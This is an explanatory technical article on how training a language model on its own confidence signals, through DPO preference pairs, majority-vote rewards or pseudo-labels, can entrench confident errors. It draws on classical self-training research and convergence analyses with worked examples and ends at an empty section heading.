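# When a Model's Own Confidence Entrenches Its Errors in Preference Fine-Tuning

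## What is preference fine-tuning, and where can a model's own confidence enter it?

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of language model training in which developers take pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and adjust the model to make answers like the better one more likely. A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, then learns the question-and-answer format from examples, and only after that learns from comparisons. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats preference fine-tuning as one of three methods of "post-training", alongside imitating example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

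The comparisons originally came from people. Lambert notes that, for the simplest family of methods, most popular datasets now contain a strong AI model's ratings of other models' outputs. Some researchers instead take the signal from the model being trained, using the probability it assigns to its own answers or how often those answers agree. These signals are inexpensive and need no human judge. But a model can be confident and wrong, and training on its confidence may then entrench the mistake. Most experiments on this problem use models of at most about 14 billion parameters and tasks with checkable answers, so there is little evidence on larger models or open-ended writing.

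### Text as probability

A language model takes a prompt and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To produce an answer, software draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product over its n tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

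Such products shrink fast as text gets longer. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about seven in ten billion. Practitioners therefore work with the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities, which is about −21 here. A log-likelihood closer to zero means the text is more probable. The first stage of training raises the log-likelihood of existing writing.

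The probability of a text differs from the probability of an answer. A model can write thousands of different derivations that all end in "12", and its probability of answering "12" is the sum of their probabilities. In practice, researchers estimate that sum by drawing, say, a hundred samples and counting how many end in "12". A model can give an answer 60% of the time even though each particular wording of it has a one-in-a-billion probability.

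### From comparisons to a training loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Judges are inconsistent, so a method that learns from their verdicts needs some account of noise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each answer a hidden score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

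Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the percentage.

The older way to use this model has two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that outputs r, by making the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update raises the probability of the high-scoring answers. Without a constraint, the language model would drift towards whatever odd text the reward model overrates. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty, β times the KL divergence from a fixed copy of the starting model, called the reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's own answers, of log(p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)). The smaller β is, the further the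 trained model can move from the reference model to increase its reward.

This objective has an exact solution, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built their method on it:

p_best(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In words, the best model is the reference model with every answer reweighted by its reward. With β at 1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by about 2.7; with β at 0.1, by about 22,000. The number Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it runs over all possible answers. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

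r(x, y) = β log(p_best(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward last term depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, and what remains contains only quantities that a computer can evaluate. Leaving out the prompt for brevity:

loss = −log σ( β log(p(chosen) / p_ref(chosen)) − β log(p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected)) )

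This is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. An answer's implicit reward is β log(p(y) / p_ref(y)), and the margin is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the margin is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), about 0.14, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63.

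The margin measures how the relative probability of the two answers has changed from the reference model, not which answer is more probable. At the first step of training it is zero for every pair, even when the rejected answer is a hundred times as probable as the chosen one. It can also grow while the chosen answer becomes less probable, provided the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Lambert describes this as a known weakness of DPO.

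The loss also has no term for whether the verdict was right. If someone swaps the two marks, the same formula pushes the model in the opposite direction. The strength of the push depends on the current margin. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the opposite order from the marks. The missing term does little harm when a careful human judge supplies the marks, but it matters much more when they come from the model's own probabilities.

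### Putting a number on confidence

A confidence signal is any number computed from a model's own outputs and used to estimate how sure the model is. Researchers use many such signals. In the formulas below, pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at position t of an n-token answer, V is the vocabulary size, and a₁ to a_N are the final answers from N samples.

| Signal | Formula | Sign of high confidence |
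| --- | --- | --- |
| Average token log-probability | (1/n) Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ) | close to zero |
| Token entropy | −(1/n) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v) | low |
| Self-certainty | −(1/(nV)) Σₜ Σᵥ log(V × pₜ(v)) | high |
| Agreement among samples | share of a₁, …, a_N equal to the answer in question | close to 1 |
| Margin | β log(p(chosen) / p_ref(chosen)) − β log(p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected)) | large, positive or negative |
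| Judge prompt's probability | p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)) | close to 1 |

The top three are computed directly from the token probabilities. Average log-probability uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, while entropy and self-certainty use the whole distribution at each position. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) introduced self-certainty and defined it as the distance of the model's distribution from a uniform one.

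Entropy and self-certainty both measure a model's confidence, but they can disagree about which prediction is more confident. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.91, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.03 at one position and 0.6, 0.398, 0.001 and 0.001 at another. The first position is more confident by entropy (0.40 against 0.69, where lower is more confident), while the second is more confident by self-certainty (2.43 against 1.27, where higher is more confident). This happens because self-certainty averages over the vocabulary, so it depends heavily on how close to zero the unlikely tokens' probabilities are. A model can therefore score as very certain when it is split almost evenly between two tokens, if it gives all the others almost no probability.

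How well a model's confidence identifies correct answers depends on how it is measured. Kang and colleagues drew 64 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a set of competition mathematics problems. Correct answers had higher self-certainty on average than incorrect ones. Perplexity, which ranks answers exactly as average log-probability does, separated the two poorly and favoured responses that contained no answer. But on mathematics with clear final answers, picking the most self-certain sample did worse than a majority vote over the same number of samples, because a few wrong samples had spuriously high scores.

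That majority vote uses agreement among samples as its signal. Measuring agreement requires a rule for deciding when two answers are the same, which is trivial for a number and hard for an essay. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides signals into certainty-based ones, which are computed from the probabilities along one answer, and ensemble-based ones, which are computed by comparing several answers.

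A judge prompt avoids the matching problem by asking the model a second question. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) append "Is this answer correct? Answer only Yes/No." to the model's answer and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" without generating more text. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses a variant, the probability of the token "True" after a similar prompt. The margin differs somewhat from all of these measures because it concerns a ranking of two answers and depends on a reference model.

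### Calibration, and what an average can hide

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The standard measure is the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. To calculate it, one sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size.

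Xie and colleagues measured this error for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on seven tasks. It was 0.07 on grade-school mathematics, where the model was right 92% of the time, and 0.26 on trivia questions without supporting text, where it was right 54% of the time. They attribute much of the error to how such models are trained. Raising the log-likelihood of representative data calibrates a model by moving its probabilities towards the frequencies in that data. Reinforcement learning and DPO raise the probability of responses that earn reward or win comparisons, which doesn't have this effect. In their experiments, further training by imitation cut Qwen3-4B's average error from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and a common form of reinforcement learning made its confidence less reliable. A model that has already gone through preference fine-tuning may therefore give unreliable confidence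 estimates for the next round.

A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be far too high on one subject. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, all with 90% confidence, and 900 are right, so its calibration error is zero. Suppose also that 100 of those answers concern one subject, and only 20 of them are right. The model is right on 880 of the other 900, or about 98%, which offsets its low accuracy on that subject. Training the model on all 1,000 answers as if they were correct gives it 100 wrong labels, 80 of them on the same subject. Errors scattered at random tend to cancel in training, but 80 errors on one subject may all push the model in the same direction.

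Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and computed confidence from the consistency of repeated answers. Over the whole set, confidence closely matched accuracy. When they split the people by nationality, confidence still matched accuracy for Americans and French people but was badly off for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

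In that case the researchers knew which groups to look at. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, searched for miscalibrated regions without naming them in advance, testing twelve language models on four benchmarks. They found such regions in many settings, though some combinations of model and benchmark showed only a fairly uniform bias. Multicalibration is a stricter standard, which *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) defines as calibration on every group in a given collection, so someone still has to supply the collection.

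### One question and four entry points

Suppose a question has one right answer, R, and one wrong answer, W. The model answers W in 60% of samples and R in 40%.

This can happen even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Among all the questions on which such a model gives its most frequent answer 60% of the time, that answer is right on 60% and wrong on 40%, and this question is one of the 40%. Calibration doesn't determine which questions the model gets wrong, so even a guarantee of good calibration, if one were possible, would not rule out an error on this one. How training affects this question depends on where the model's confidence enters training, which can happen in four places.

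A model's confidence can serve as the preference label. A developer samples several answers from the model, marks one that agrees with the majority as chosen and one that does not as rejected, and trains on the pair with DPO. On this question, W is chosen and R is rejected, so the update moves probability from the right answer to the wrong one. No later step in the procedure introduces anything that could reverse that choice.

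The model's confidence can also scale the update. The label may come from elsewhere, perhaps from a person who correctly marked R as chosen, and the confidence signal multiplies the loss for that pair. If the weight is the model's own confidence in the chosen answer, this correctly labeled pair gets a weight of 0.4, while a pair the model already gets right might get 0.95. The update still goes in the correct direction, but it is smaller. A filter that throws out low-confidence pairs is the extreme case, with weights of 0 and 1.

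Third, confidence can set the order of training. A developer who trains on high-confidence pairs first would put this question after those with 95% agreement, but every pair would keep its label and its full weight. The order matters only because the model has changed by the time it reaches a later pair, unless training stops early and the last pairs are never used. Confidence can also help determine which questions are written. He and colleagues describe R-Zero, a system in which one model writes problems and another solves them, and the writer is rewarded most for problems on which the solver's confidence is near 50%. The 60/40 question is close to ideal by that measure.

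Finally, confidence can be the reward that training maximises. Under a majority-vote reward, each sampled answer earns 1 if it agrees with the model's most frequent answer and 0 if it does not. Every W earns 1 and every R earns 0, the reverse of what an answer key would give. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses self-certainty as its only reward. Its method, Intuitor, draws several answers to each question, scores them by self-certainty, and raises the probability of those that score high relative to the group.

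These four uses differ in how much outside information they keep. Weighting and ordering can both work with correct human labels, in which case they can at worst slow or prevent the correction of an error. A self-assigned label or reward replaces the outside judgment, so a confident mistake can train the model toward the wrong answer.

### Whose confidence?

The confidence can also come from a model other than the one in training. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) points out that a small model can score answers that a larger one wrote. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses such an arrangement in preference fine-tuning. A weak model first learns to predict preferences from a small set of human verdicts. It then labels new pairs, and a stronger model trains on those pairs, weighted by the weak model's confidence. This confidence determines which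 answer is preferred and scales the update. But it is based on human judgements rather than the stronger model's own, and it stays the same as the stronger model changes.

A method can have one of those advantages without the other. A second model helps with the 60/40 question only if it tends to give R where the first gives W, and two models trained on similar text may well make the same mistake. A frozen copy of the model in training has only the second advantage. Its confidence in W cannot rise during training, but it starts at the same 60%.

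## What happened when earlier systems learned from their own confident guesses?

Researchers used self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, decades before anyone applied it to large language models. They fit a model to a few labelled examples, had it label a much larger unlabelled set, and trained again on the result. This often worked very well, but it had a recurring failure in which a wrong guess became a training label and the retrained model repeated the error with more confidence.

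### Word senses and word lists

*Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) used self-training to identify which sense of an ambiguous word a sentence contains. For "plant", Yarowsky started with 7,538 unlabelled sentences and chose one clue per sense, "life" for the organism and "manufacturing" for the factory, which labelled 188 of them. A classifier trained on those sentences found further clues, such as "animal" and "equipment". Yarowsky then used it to label the rest, kept the labels whose probability exceeded a threshold, and retrained it on the larger set, repeating until the set stopped changing. Average accuracy over twelve words was 96.5%, against 96.1% for the same kind of classifier trained on hand-labelled sentences. Only the self-trained classifier used a rule that a word usually keeps one sense within a document, and without that rule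 it reached 95.5%.

This system could correct its mistakes because a sentence kept its label only while the probability stayed above the threshold, and most sentences contained several clues to the same sense. Yarowsky warned that some strong clues could still "become entrenched as indicators for the wrong class". To discourage this, the program periodically used a wider window of surrounding words and randomly varied the threshold.

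Poor seed words could also ruin the result. For "sake" (benefit or drink), starting with one seed word per sense gave 59.6% accuracy, lower than the 82.8% from always guessing the more common sense. Starting with seeds taken from dictionary definitions gave 95.8%.

Programs that built word lists had more trouble. Such a program starts with a few members of a category, finds the phrases that surround them, uses those phrases to find new members, and repeats. *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity* (McIntosh and Curran, 2009) gives an example of semantic drift, in which a list of female first names can pick up "Iris" and "Rose", and the phrases around those words then bring in other flowers. McIntosh and Curran ran two algorithms on medical abstracts to build lists for ten categories. Each list started with five terms and grew by five per round for 200 rounds. With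 the better algorithm, 90.3% of the first 200 terms were correct, but only 62.0% of terms 801 to 1,000 were.

Each round had to add five terms, however weak the remaining candidates were, and wrong terms helped to choose later ones. McIntosh and Curran added a filter that compares each new term with the earliest and most recent additions. Because the early terms are mostly correct, a new term that resembles only the recent ones is a sign of drift. The filter raised precision on large lists by over 10%.

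### From low entropy to high thresholds

In the mid-2000s Grandvalet and Bengio proposed entropy minimisation, which adds the average entropy of a model's predictions on unlabelled data to its training loss, so that training pushes those predictions towards certainty. Lee's pseudo-labels, from 2013, do something similar more directly by treating the model's most probable class as if a person had supplied it as the label. Wei, Shen and colleagues note in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) that the two methods are equivalent in certain settings if the pseudo-labels change at every step. With either method, if the model gives one class a 60% probability, training pushes that probability towards 100%, whether or not the class is correct.

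An obvious precaution is to use only confident predictions. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, did this for image classification with a threshold of 0.95. One unlabelled image goes through these steps:

1. The program makes a lightly altered copy, flipped or shifted a little, and the model computes a probability for each class.
2. If the highest probability is below 0.95, the image has no effect on this update.
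3. Otherwise the most probable class becomes the pseudo-label.
4. The program makes a heavily distorted copy of the same image. The loss is −log of the probability that the model gives the pseudo-label on this copy.
5. Training adds this loss to the usual loss on labelled images and updates the model, which will label the image afresh next time.

The distortion in step 4 gives the model something to learn. On the lightly altered copy, the loss would be at most −log 0.95, about 0.05. If the model gives the pseudo-label a probability of 0.5 on the distorted copy, the loss is 0.69.

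On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, FixMatch had an error rate of 5.07% with 250 labelled images, compared with 49.78% for plain pseudo-labelling. Sohn and colleagues also varied the confidence threshold. Higher values made the pseudo-labels more accurate but left fewer of them, and 0.95 gave the lowest error. A low threshold reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points.

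Some invented but plausible numbers show what a threshold does to the errors. Suppose a model labels 10,000 images:

| Confidence | Images | Share correct | Wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.95 | 6,000 | 98% | 120 |
| 0.5 to 0.95 | 3,000 | 75% | 750 |
| Below 0.5 | 1,000 | 40% | 600 |

Without a confidence threshold, 14.7% of the training labels are wrong. A threshold of 0.95 reduces that to 2%, but on each of the 120 remaining errors, the model gives the correct class a probability below 5%. The threshold has kept only the mistakes the model was most confident in. The confidence score doesn't distinguish these 120 from the 5,880 correct labels that also passed. Training on the errors makes the model even more confident in them, so they will probably pass the threshold again in the next round.

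An experiment by Sohn and colleagues shows that a threshold isn't enough. When they replaced the heavy distortion in step 4 with light alteration, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, barely better than guessing randomly among ten classes.

### Measuring confirmation bias

In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied confirmation bias, which they define as a network overfitting to its own incorrect pseudo-labels. Their main experiments used a 13-layer image network on CIFAR-10, with labels for either 500 or 4,000 images. The network trained on the labelled images for ten passes and then on all the images, with its new predictions replacing the pseudo-labels after each pass.

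Even their plain version used soft labels, meaning the network's full set of class probabilities instead of its top choice. They had found that soft labels did better than hard ones, though they don't report by how much. To this baseline they added two remedies. Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportions, so that a picture that is 70% cat and 30% truck has a 70/30 label, which discourages extreme confidence. The other remedy guarantees a minimum number of truly labelled images, here 16, in every training batch of 100. These are the error rates on held-out images:

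| Method | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soft pseudo-labels alone | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| With at least 16 true labels per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| With mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| With both | 13.68% | 6.90% |

With 500 labels, an ordinary batch contains about one true label, and the self-assigned labels dominate the loss. That is why requiring a minimum number of true labels per batch helps so much with 500 labels and so little with 4,000. Plain pseudo-labelling may also have been worse than ignoring the unlabelled images. A network trained on the 500 labels alone had a test error of 43.64%, but the comparison is rough because that network also used dropout and extra data augmentation.

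Arazo and colleagues also tracked how certain the network was about the images it got wrong. Without the remedies, this certainty rose sharply during training. They measured it as the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the prediction, which is the same as self-certainty apart from a constant. Researchers now use self-certainty to reward language models, but Arazo and colleagues had already used it to gauge how badly a classifier was entrenching its errors.

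How well the remedies worked depended on the network. With both remedies and 500 labels, a different architecture still had an error of 29.50%, because it fitted wrong pseudo-labels while failing to learn the true ones. Dropout and further image distortion reduced the error to 10.94%. With only 250 labels, the 13-layer network reached a test error of 9.37% using the full set of remedies, but two other architectures stayed near 24%.

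Performance can drop suddenly as the number of true labels decreases. In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) used a method related to FixMatch to train a small network on "two moons", an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. The final pseudo-labels were almost equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 true labels per class, but much less accurate with 2. After the first 25 of 200 training iterations, the network corrected few of its remaining errors. Supplying better pseudo-labels for a short period helped most at the very beginning of training.

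### Letting true labels correct the labeller

A batch minimum uses true labels to teach the model directly. Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Meta Pseudo Labels*, used them to test whether the pseudo-labels were doing any good. Their method has two networks, a teacher that labels images and a student that learns from those labels. After each student update, the program measures the student's loss on a batch of truly labelled images. It then adjusts the teacher to produce labels that make this loss smaller:

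minimise over the teacher: L_labelled(student − η × ∇L_pseudo(teacher, student))

The expression in brackets is the student after one update on the teacher's labels, with η as the step size. A confident wrong label now raises the teacher's loss if learning from it makes the student worse on examples with known answers.

On a two-moons set with 2,000 points and six true labels, ordinary pseudo-labelling typically inherited a bad boundary from the initial classifier and got half the points wrong, including some of the six labelled ones. Meta Pseudo Labels usually found the right boundary. It also reached 73.89% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with labels for 10% of the training images. The method Pham and colleagues used to help train the teacher reached 68.07% by itself. Some of that gap may come from the student's final training on true labels, and each figure is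 from a single run. With all of ImageNet's labels and a very large unlabelled collection, Meta Pseudo Labels set a record of 90.2%.

The feedback can correct only errors that affect performance on the labelled examples. If the teacher is wrong about a subject those examples don't cover, the loss may show little or no sign of the problem.

### When theory predicts that self-training will work

Wei and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how a model can become more accurate than the labels it learns from. Two examples are neighbours if small alterations of each can produce the same image. The theorem has two main assumptions. The first, expansion, is that any fairly small group of examples within a class has a neighbourhood in that class several times the group's size. The second, separation, is that neighbours seldom belong to different classes. Under these assumptions, a classifier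 that fits the pseudo-labels while giving neighbours the same label will be more accurate than the model that produced those pseudo-labels.

For example, a labeller might call 100 of 1,000 dog photographs cats. If groups of this size expand fourfold, the 100 and their neighbours total at least 400 photographs, so at least 300 of them have the correct label. A classifier that has to give neighbours the same label can't match both sets of labels, and it contradicts fewer labels by going against the 100 than by going against the 300.

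This fits the FixMatch experiment, where training collapsed without the heavy distortions used to make the model treat altered copies of an image alike. It also shows that clustered errors will survive. Consistency can correct scattered mistakes because their neighbours are correct, but if a model is wrong about nearly everything on one subject, most of the neighbours are wrong too, and consistency spreads the mistake.

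The labeller therefore has to be accurate enough at the start. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) extends the theorem to cases where some errors count more than others, and requires groups as large as the labeller's set of errors to expand more than threefold. No group can expand beyond the whole dataset, so a labeller with a weighted error rate of a third or more fails this condition.

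Self-training can also adapt a classifier to data that change gradually. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) compares adapting a classifier directly to the final data with adapting it through a series of intermediate sets, each labelled by the classifier from the previous step. If each shift is small, most labels are still correct when the classifier learns from them. But Takahashi (2022) points out in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* that the paper's guarantee assumes unlimited unlabelled data at every step and an initial classifier that is already close to the best possible.

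Takahashi's own analysis is of how the number of rounds affects self-training in a linear classifier that separates two overlapping clouds of points. It uses a method from statistical physics that is usually accurate but not fully rigorous. With few rounds, it works best to select reliable pseudo-labels, make them fairly hard and update the model a lot each time. With many rounds, soft labels and small updates work better, because each round can then extract information while adding almost no noise. When one class is much more common than the other, plain self-training still improves on the initial classifier but falls well short of training on true labels.

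More rounds can also do harm. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) analysed linear regression with more features than data points, where a model trains once on noisy labels and afterwards only on its own predictions for fresh inputs. Each round removes some noise and some of the true pattern. One case covered by the paper's formulas has twice as many features as data points and a pattern lying along a direction in which the data vary 25 times as much as in others. In that case, each round halves the error variance left by the original noise and keeps about 96% of the pattern. After ten rounds, a thousandth of that variance remains, but only 65% of the pattern. Total error therefore falls at first and later rises, so there is a best time to stop.

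The filtering in this model preserves whatever lies along the directions in which the data vary most, whether it is correct or mistaken.

### From images to preference pairs

Pseudo-labelling needs little change to work on preference pairs, because choosing the better of two answers can be treated as a two-class problem. A developer can also use soft labels, such as marking a pair 70/30. *PerSPL* (2026) describes a pseudo-labelling method for learning individual users' preferences. A reward model first learns from labelled comparisons alone, then labels more comparisons, and the system keeps those that pass a confidence rule. The system fits its confidence calibration only to the original labelled comparisons and restarts the reward model from random weights in each round. A wrong pseudo-label can still influence the next round, but the model doesn't start that round with the mistake in its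 weights.

Other parts of the classical method have no close equivalent in preference tuning. Arazo and colleagues kept their network from putting everything in one class by penalising it when its average predictions strayed from an equal share for each of the ten classes. Nobody knows the right shares for all possible answers to an open-ended prompt. Even with images, having many classes causes difficulty. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2021) found in *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* that FixMatch's accuracy dropped rapidly as they went from 10 bird species to 200, with 15% of the images labelled throughout. The accuracy of its pseudo-labels also fell. Some of the drop in FixMatch's accuracy is because 200 species are harder to tell apart. Their networks also started from scratch, whereas a language model is trained extensively before preference tuning and may start with much better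 guesses.

Neighbours are harder to define for text than for images. A flipped photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but changing one digit in a maths problem usually changes the answer. Paraphrasing the problem is closer to flipping a photograph, although a model may well make the same mistake on every paraphrase. Separation is also doubtful, because two essays can be almost equally good.

The biggest difference is where the training data come from. A classifier's photographs exist independently of the classifier, so if it mislabels one, a later version can still label it correctly. In preference tuning, the model often writes the answers it learns from. On the earlier 60/40 question, eight samples will include at least one correct answer about 98% of the time. If training raises the wrong answer's share to 95%, that chance falls to about 34%, and the rest of the time there is no correct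 answer to prefer.

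## How does training on its own answers turn a likely mistake into a certain one?

In the earlier example, a model answers a question wrongly (W) in 60% of samples and correctly (R) in 40%. We now train the model on that question alone with a majority-vote reward. Each round of training changes the model's answer probabilities, which affect the next vote and therefore the next reward. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume for now that W always wins the vote and that each round finds the exact optimum of its objective.

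### Three rounds on one question

The objective is the same KL-penalised one from which DPO is derived, so its solution reweights each answer by e^(reward/β). W matches the majority and has a reward of 1, while R has a reward of 0. The odds of W, meaning its probability divided by that of everything else, therefore grow by a factor of e^(1/β):

new odds of W = old odds of W × e^(1/β)

He and colleagues derive this update with the latest model as the reference model in each round. With β at 1, every round multiplies the odds by about 2.72:

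| Round | Odds of W | Probability of W | Probability of R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 4.1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 30.1 | 97% | 3% |

The calculation doesn't depend on W being wrong. If the model had started with R at 60%, the same three rounds would have taken R to 97%.

The compounding depends on replacing the reference model. If the reference model stays fixed and W keeps winning, the second round has the same objective and solution as the first, so W stays at 80%. But keeping the reference model fixed protects R only if β is fairly large. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and a single round takes W to 99.997%.

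In practice, developers usually take only one or a few gradient steps before drawing new samples, so training rarely reaches the optimum before the next vote. If each step covers a tenth of the distance to the optimum, W goes from 60% to 62% and then to 64%. W still moves in the same direction, but over many more votes.

### What the convergence theorem needs

He and colleagues assume that the most frequent sampled answer is the same in every round and that its probability rises at every step. Under these assumptions, they prove that this probability converges to 1, while the combined share of all other answers shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round. The final model gives only the answer that was most frequent at the start, and the different wordings of that answer keep their original proportions.

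A rising probability isn't enough for this conclusion. W could go from 60% to 65%, then 67.5%, then 68.75%, rising at every step without ever passing 70%. The proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger condition, which is that every update covers at least some fixed fraction η of the distance to the optimum. Under that condition W does converge to 100%, and the share of other answers eventually shrinks by a factor of at most

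1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β))

per step. With β at 1, this is 0.37 for full updates and 0.94 for updates that cover a tenth of the distance. The stated rate therefore holds only for full updates, and even then only in the limit. In the table above, R's share shrinks by factors of 0.49, 0.42 and 0.39.

He and colleagues also tested the assumptions by training on four mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per step. The most frequent answer started with only 7% to 15% of the samples. Its share rose at each of the first ten steps and reached 98.5% to 99.8% after 50, and no other answer overtook it. Over the last 30 steps, the share of the other answers shrank by roughly 8 to 12% per step, which is close to the geometric pattern but much slower than the rate for full updates at β = 1.

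### The average push from a small update

In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) calculates the average effect of a small update when a question has two possible answers, W and R, and the model draws three samples. The model samples W with probability p and R with probability 1 − p. Reinforcing a sampled W raises W's log-odds in proportion to 1 − p, and reinforcing a sampled R lowers them in proportion to p. Weighting each effect by the probability of sampling that answer gives both the same factor, p(1 − p).

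They differ in how often each answer earns the reward. A sampled W wins the vote unless both other samples are R, which gives a probability of 1 − (1 − p)². A sampled R wins with probability 1 − p². The first minus the second is 2p − 1, so the average push on W's log-odds, for a step size of 1, is

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Multiplying by p(1 − p) again gives the approximate change in W's probability:

| Probability of W | Average push on log-odds | Change in probability, percentage points |
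| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | −0.048 | −1.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | +0.048 | +1.2 |
| 80% | +0.096 | +1.5 |
| 95% | +0.043 | +0.2 |
| 99% | +0.010 | +0.01 |

The push changes sign when W's probability is one half because the likely majority answer changes there. Below one half, a sampled R is more likely than a sampled W to be in the majority, so training drives W's probability toward zero. At exactly one half, the average push is zero, but training amplifies any small departure. *Co-RL* (2026) extends this to any odd number of samples and proves that an answer starting below one half keeps losing probability.

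The push almost disappears when the model is nearly certain of W. At 99%, all three samples are W about 97% of the time. Many versions of reinforcement learning, including the widely used GRPO, compare each reward with the average for its group, so a unanimous group produces no update. The plain version still updates on unanimous groups, but an answer at 99% has very little probability left to gain. Ding shows that with three samples, the average push in the two cases differs only by a constant factor. R wins a vote only about three times in 10,000, so training effectively stops with the mistake in place.

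This freezing also conflicts with the condition in He and colleagues' proof. In Ding's model, when R is rare, each update removes an amount proportional to the square of R's share. R therefore takes about twice as many steps to fall from 0.5% to 0.25% as from 1% to 0.5%, and each step covers a smaller fraction of the remaining distance to the optimum than the last. W still converges to 100%, but not geometrically. The four problems above converged faster, so this simple model probably understates how strongly a real network responds late in training.

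### When chance picks the winner

So far W has won every vote, or at least had its expected effect, but real groups of samples are small enough that R can win too. With eight samples and random tie-breaking, R wins about 29% of the votes on the 60/40 question. *PowerFlow* (2026) avoids this complication by using the expected reward over all possible votes. It proves that under exact updates the model converges to whichever answer was most probable at the start, but the theorem doesn't cover training on sampled votes.

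*The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the sampled process. When two answers start close together, a few early votes can put either one ahead, and the reward then widens the lead. If each answer has its own adjustable score and the steps are small, the runner-up's chance of winning depends on the initial gap in log-odds divided by the square root of the step size, so larger steps make the outcome depend more on luck.

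Suppose there are two answers and three samples, and a two-to-one vote shifts the log-odds by about 0.04. Under their formula, R ends up as the final answer in about 3% of runs that start from 60/40 and about 35% of runs that start from 52/48. The assumption that the leading answer never changes is therefore reasonable only when the lead is clear.

In a network, the winning answer depends on more than luck because answers share parameters. An update that lowers the probability of a third answer can also lower the probability of one of the two leading answers more than the other. Hwang and colleagues find that this can make the answer that starts second the expected winner. Before training, they measured how updates to one answer affect the others and used this to predict which answer would win. Their predictions beat a statistical model that used the initial probabilities, even though that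 model was fitted to the actual outcomes.

The experiments used three models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions with ten options and single-letter answers. For one model, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was right in 113 of the 500 questions, so switching to the runner-up would have corrected the mistake. But there is little time for this to happen. Hwang and colleagues count a question as decided when one answer reaches 95%, and in the runs they continued to 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions later changed its leading answer. The experiments did not test free-form answers or long chains of reasoning.

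### Twenty-five problems, one at a time

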